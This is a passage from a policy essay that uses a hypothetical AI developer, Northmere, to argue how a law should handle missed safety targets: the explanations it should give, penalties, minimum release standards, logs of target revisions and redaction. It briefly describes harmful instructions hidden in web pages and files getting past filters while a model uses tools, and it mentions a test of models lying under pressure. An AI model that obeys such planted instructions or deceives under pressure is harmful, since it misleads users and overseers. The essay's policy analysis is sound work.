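> We are proud that our safeguards blocked the great majority of harmful requests in 2028. The target was ambitious, and the test included scenarios that differ from typical use. We take safety seriously and will keep investing in stronger protections.

All of this may be true, but a reader learns almost nothing from it. Northmere blames the target and the test, as agencies did in the weaker reports that Ellig reviewed. The remark about untypical scenarios suggests that one part of the test went badly, but Northmere doesn't say which part or how badly. Northmere could also publish the same three sentences every year.

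An adequate explanation is longer:

> We blocked 455 of 500 requests and needed 475. In chat we blocked 388 of 400, but when the model was using tools we blocked only 67 of 100. In 24 of the 33 tool failures, the harmful instructions were in a web page or file that the model opened. Our filters read only what users type. We found this gap in March 2028 and chose to finish our fourth model first. We will extend the filters to web pages and files by July 31, 2029. In the October 2029 test, we expect to block at least 87 of the 100 tool requests, which would bring us to 475 if our chat results hold. Until the new filters work, only customers whose identity we have checked can use the browsing tool. We do not yet know why the other nine harmful tool requests got through, and will publish what we find by September 30.

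Customers who use Northmere's model only for chat learn that the problem mostly affects other uses, and those who let it browse the web learn of a risk that wasn't visible in the overall score of 91%. Anyone can check whether the plan is large enough, because blocking 20 of the 24 requests hidden in pages and files would be enough to reach 87. The temporary limit on browsing goes beyond what GPRA requires of agencies, but it matters here because the gap will remain for at least two more months.

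Readers also learn that Northmere found the gap in time but decided not to fix it because it put a product first. Its lawyers would want to remove this admission more than any other sentence, and a narrow safe harbour would matter most here. Without that admission, readers might think that the company had only just discovered the problem and that better testing would prevent the next one.

### A second missed year

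In October 2029, the outside firm runs a new test with the same mix of requests. Northmere blocks 460 of 500, or 92%, and misses its target again. It blocks 389 of the 400 chat requests and 71 of the 100 with tools. The confidence interval for the overall rate runs from about 89.3% to 94.1%, so the data do not show that the safeguards have improved since 2028.

Northmere finished the new filters on time, as promised, but it had expected them to block 87 tool requests. Readers of the adequate explanation can conclude that the filters work badly or that the company misunderstood the cause. If Northmere had published the empty explanation, readers would have no prediction to compare with the result.

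One way the law could respond to the second miss is to require only another published explanation. GovAI notes that Anthropic relies on something similar for its Roadmap, where falling short would "reflect poorly" on the company.

It could also require an improvement plan, like the one agencies once had to submit to OMB after missing a goal. Northmere would name an executive, state how many engineers it will assign, and set milestones for tool requests, such as blocking 75% by March 2030 and 87% by September. Northmere would need larger tests to measure this progress, because a score of 80% on only 100 requests has a confidence interval of about 71% to 87%, too wide to show whether the plan is on track.

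The strictest response would be to stop Northmere from releasing new models until it reaches 95%.

Each response also affects which target Northmere chooses. Suppose before 2028 it can promise either 95% or 85%. It thinks it has a 30% chance of missing the harder target two years in a row, and a 2% chance of missing the easier one twice. It could also keep the harder target and spend $20 million on better safeguards, which would cut the 30% to 5%. The table shows how much Northmere would expect to save with each choice, given an assumed cost for each response.

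| Response to a second miss | Cost to Northmere | Expected saving from the easier target | Expected saving from better safeguards, before their $20 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication only | $2 million | $0.56 million | $0.5 million |
| Improvement plan | $6 million | $1.68 million | $1.5 million |
| No new releases | $200 million | $56 million | $50 million |

An easier target lowers the chance of a second miss by 28 percentage points, and better safeguards lower it by 25. The expected saving from each is that share of what a second miss would cost. If the law requires only publication or a plan, the penalty alone gives Northmere no reason to spend $20 million on safeguards. If the law bans releases, that spending saves Northmere a net $30 million. But Northmere would save $56 million by setting its target at 85%, and with results of 91% and 92% it would report success in both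 years.

A ban on releases would therefore suit a minimum standard set by someone else, but would work badly for targets that companies choose themselves. The AI office could, for example, set a minimum of 90% for all large developers and let Northmere aim higher. If Northmere fell below the minimum, it could not release new models. If it met the minimum but missed its own target, it would only have to explain the miss the first time and produce an improvement plan the second. It could then promise 95% without putting a release at risk.

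Northmere's score of 92% is above the 90% floor, but its confidence interval starts at 89.3%, so the true rate could be below the floor. The law has to state whether the score or the lower end of the interval must meet the floor. Using the lower end is safer for the public, and a company can narrow the interval by paying for a larger test. With 2,000 requests, a score of 92% would have an interval of about 90.7% to 93.1% and would pass.

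A limit can also be narrower than a complete ban. Northmere's chat safeguards already work fairly well, so the AI office could let it release new models for chat and allow only vetted customers to use them with tools. This would cost Northmere less and still deal with the weakness the test found. xAI (2026) lists this kind of "tiered availability" among the steps it may take to reduce risk.

### What the law should settle

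Northmere released its fourth model before its risk report was ready. If it reported only once a year, the public might not learn why until May 30, 2029, more than ten months later. GPRA calls for more frequent updates on indicators that provide especially valuable data, if the extra work is reasonable.

The law should require AI developers to publish test results on the day they release a model and to explain any related missed target within 30 days. The yearly report would collect these results and explanations and add goals that do not depend on releases, such as the one on security. It would also show results from earlier years side by side, so that readers could spot problems that persisted from one model to the next.

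OpenAI already combines the two schedules to some extent. It publishes details of its assessments when a model launches, and checks every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models. But it considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. A law should cancel that exception if the company postpones the release.

**Approval of targets.** Northmere should write its own goals, because it knows its systems best and a law that dictated them would be easier to challenge under the First Amendment. Before the year begins, the AI office should check only that an outsider could tell whether Northmere had missed each goal. The office would set levels itself only for the few minimum standards that can stop a release.

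Those levels need to be chosen carefully, because a precise number can still be a weak standard. xAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to deploy a model with a dishonesty rate just under 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Even Northmere's 95% would offer little protection against an attacker who keeps trying.

The AI office should have 30 days to object to a plan and should publish its decision. If it does not respond, the plan should take effect as written. Some vague goals would get through, but the company would still have goals if the office did nothing. The old steps for agencies could stall if OMB did not act.

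**Revisions.** Suppose that in September 2028 Northmere's own tests suggest it will block only 91%, and it lowers the target from 95% to 90%. It may have a good reason, such as evidence that the test is unrealistic. The law should allow the change but require Northmere to report the result against both targets, as a miss at 95% and a success at 90%. Each entry in a public log should give the old and new wording, the date, the reason, the executive who approved the change, and whether the change makes the goal easier to meet.

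Anthropic's archive of past goals is a good model for most of this, but it lists the project on extreme security as "Completed" when the company had only "broadly achieved" it. Under the law, a company would have to mark each goal as met, unmet or withdrawn.

The log should also show when a new rule takes effect. After its late evaluations in 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests, which is a reasonable aim. Under the law proposed here, the three-month rule would still have applied until the end of the reporting year unless Anthropic reported against both intervals.

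Northmere should be able to redact the exact requests that got past its filters and the route the hired attackers took. It should have to publish every target, result, sample size and deadline, and explain the cause of each miss in general terms. For the security goal, it could write that it had not monitored one type of account at weekends and had since fixed this. The AI office would receive the full details in a confidential appendix.

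Someone outside the company should also judge whether it has hidden too much. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers of its Risk Reports to comment publicly on the redactions, including whether any hidden material bears on their disagreements with the company. But it requires a full review only when a report both covers a highly capable model and leaves out information a reasonable safety researcher would consider important, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. A law could require the same comments on every yearly report.

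### What companies would have to rewrite

Under such a law, the developers' current frameworks would need changes in several places:

- **A number for releases.** On June 30, 2026, xAI replaced the framework that contained its 1-in-20 limit. The new version has no such number, and promises only that the company will proceed if it determines that the risks are acceptable. It gives no reason for the change. xAI would have to restore a limit and name the test, including the share of requests that involve tools.
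- **A named decision-maker.** At Google DeepMind, "the appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The company would have to name that body and record its decisions, so that readers know who approved a release.
- **A count for security work.** Instead of "a strong majority" of its security improvements, Anthropic could promise, for example, 32 of 40 items and identify in a confidential appendix the ten that it must not leave out.
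- **A public list of breaches.** If Anthropic confirms that it has broken its policy in a way that creates a material safety risk, it promises to tell its board and says that it "may" also tell the public. The law would require it to list every confirmed breach in its yearly report.
- **A dated remedy.** OpenAI promises to write and carry out a remediation plan when it finds that it has departed from the EU code. It would have to do the same for departures from any of its safety commitments, and publish the plan with a deadline.

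These companies can act before a law requires them to. OpenAI was already rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to Axios, and could use the new version to state what test its safeguards must pass, what score they need and who will run the test.
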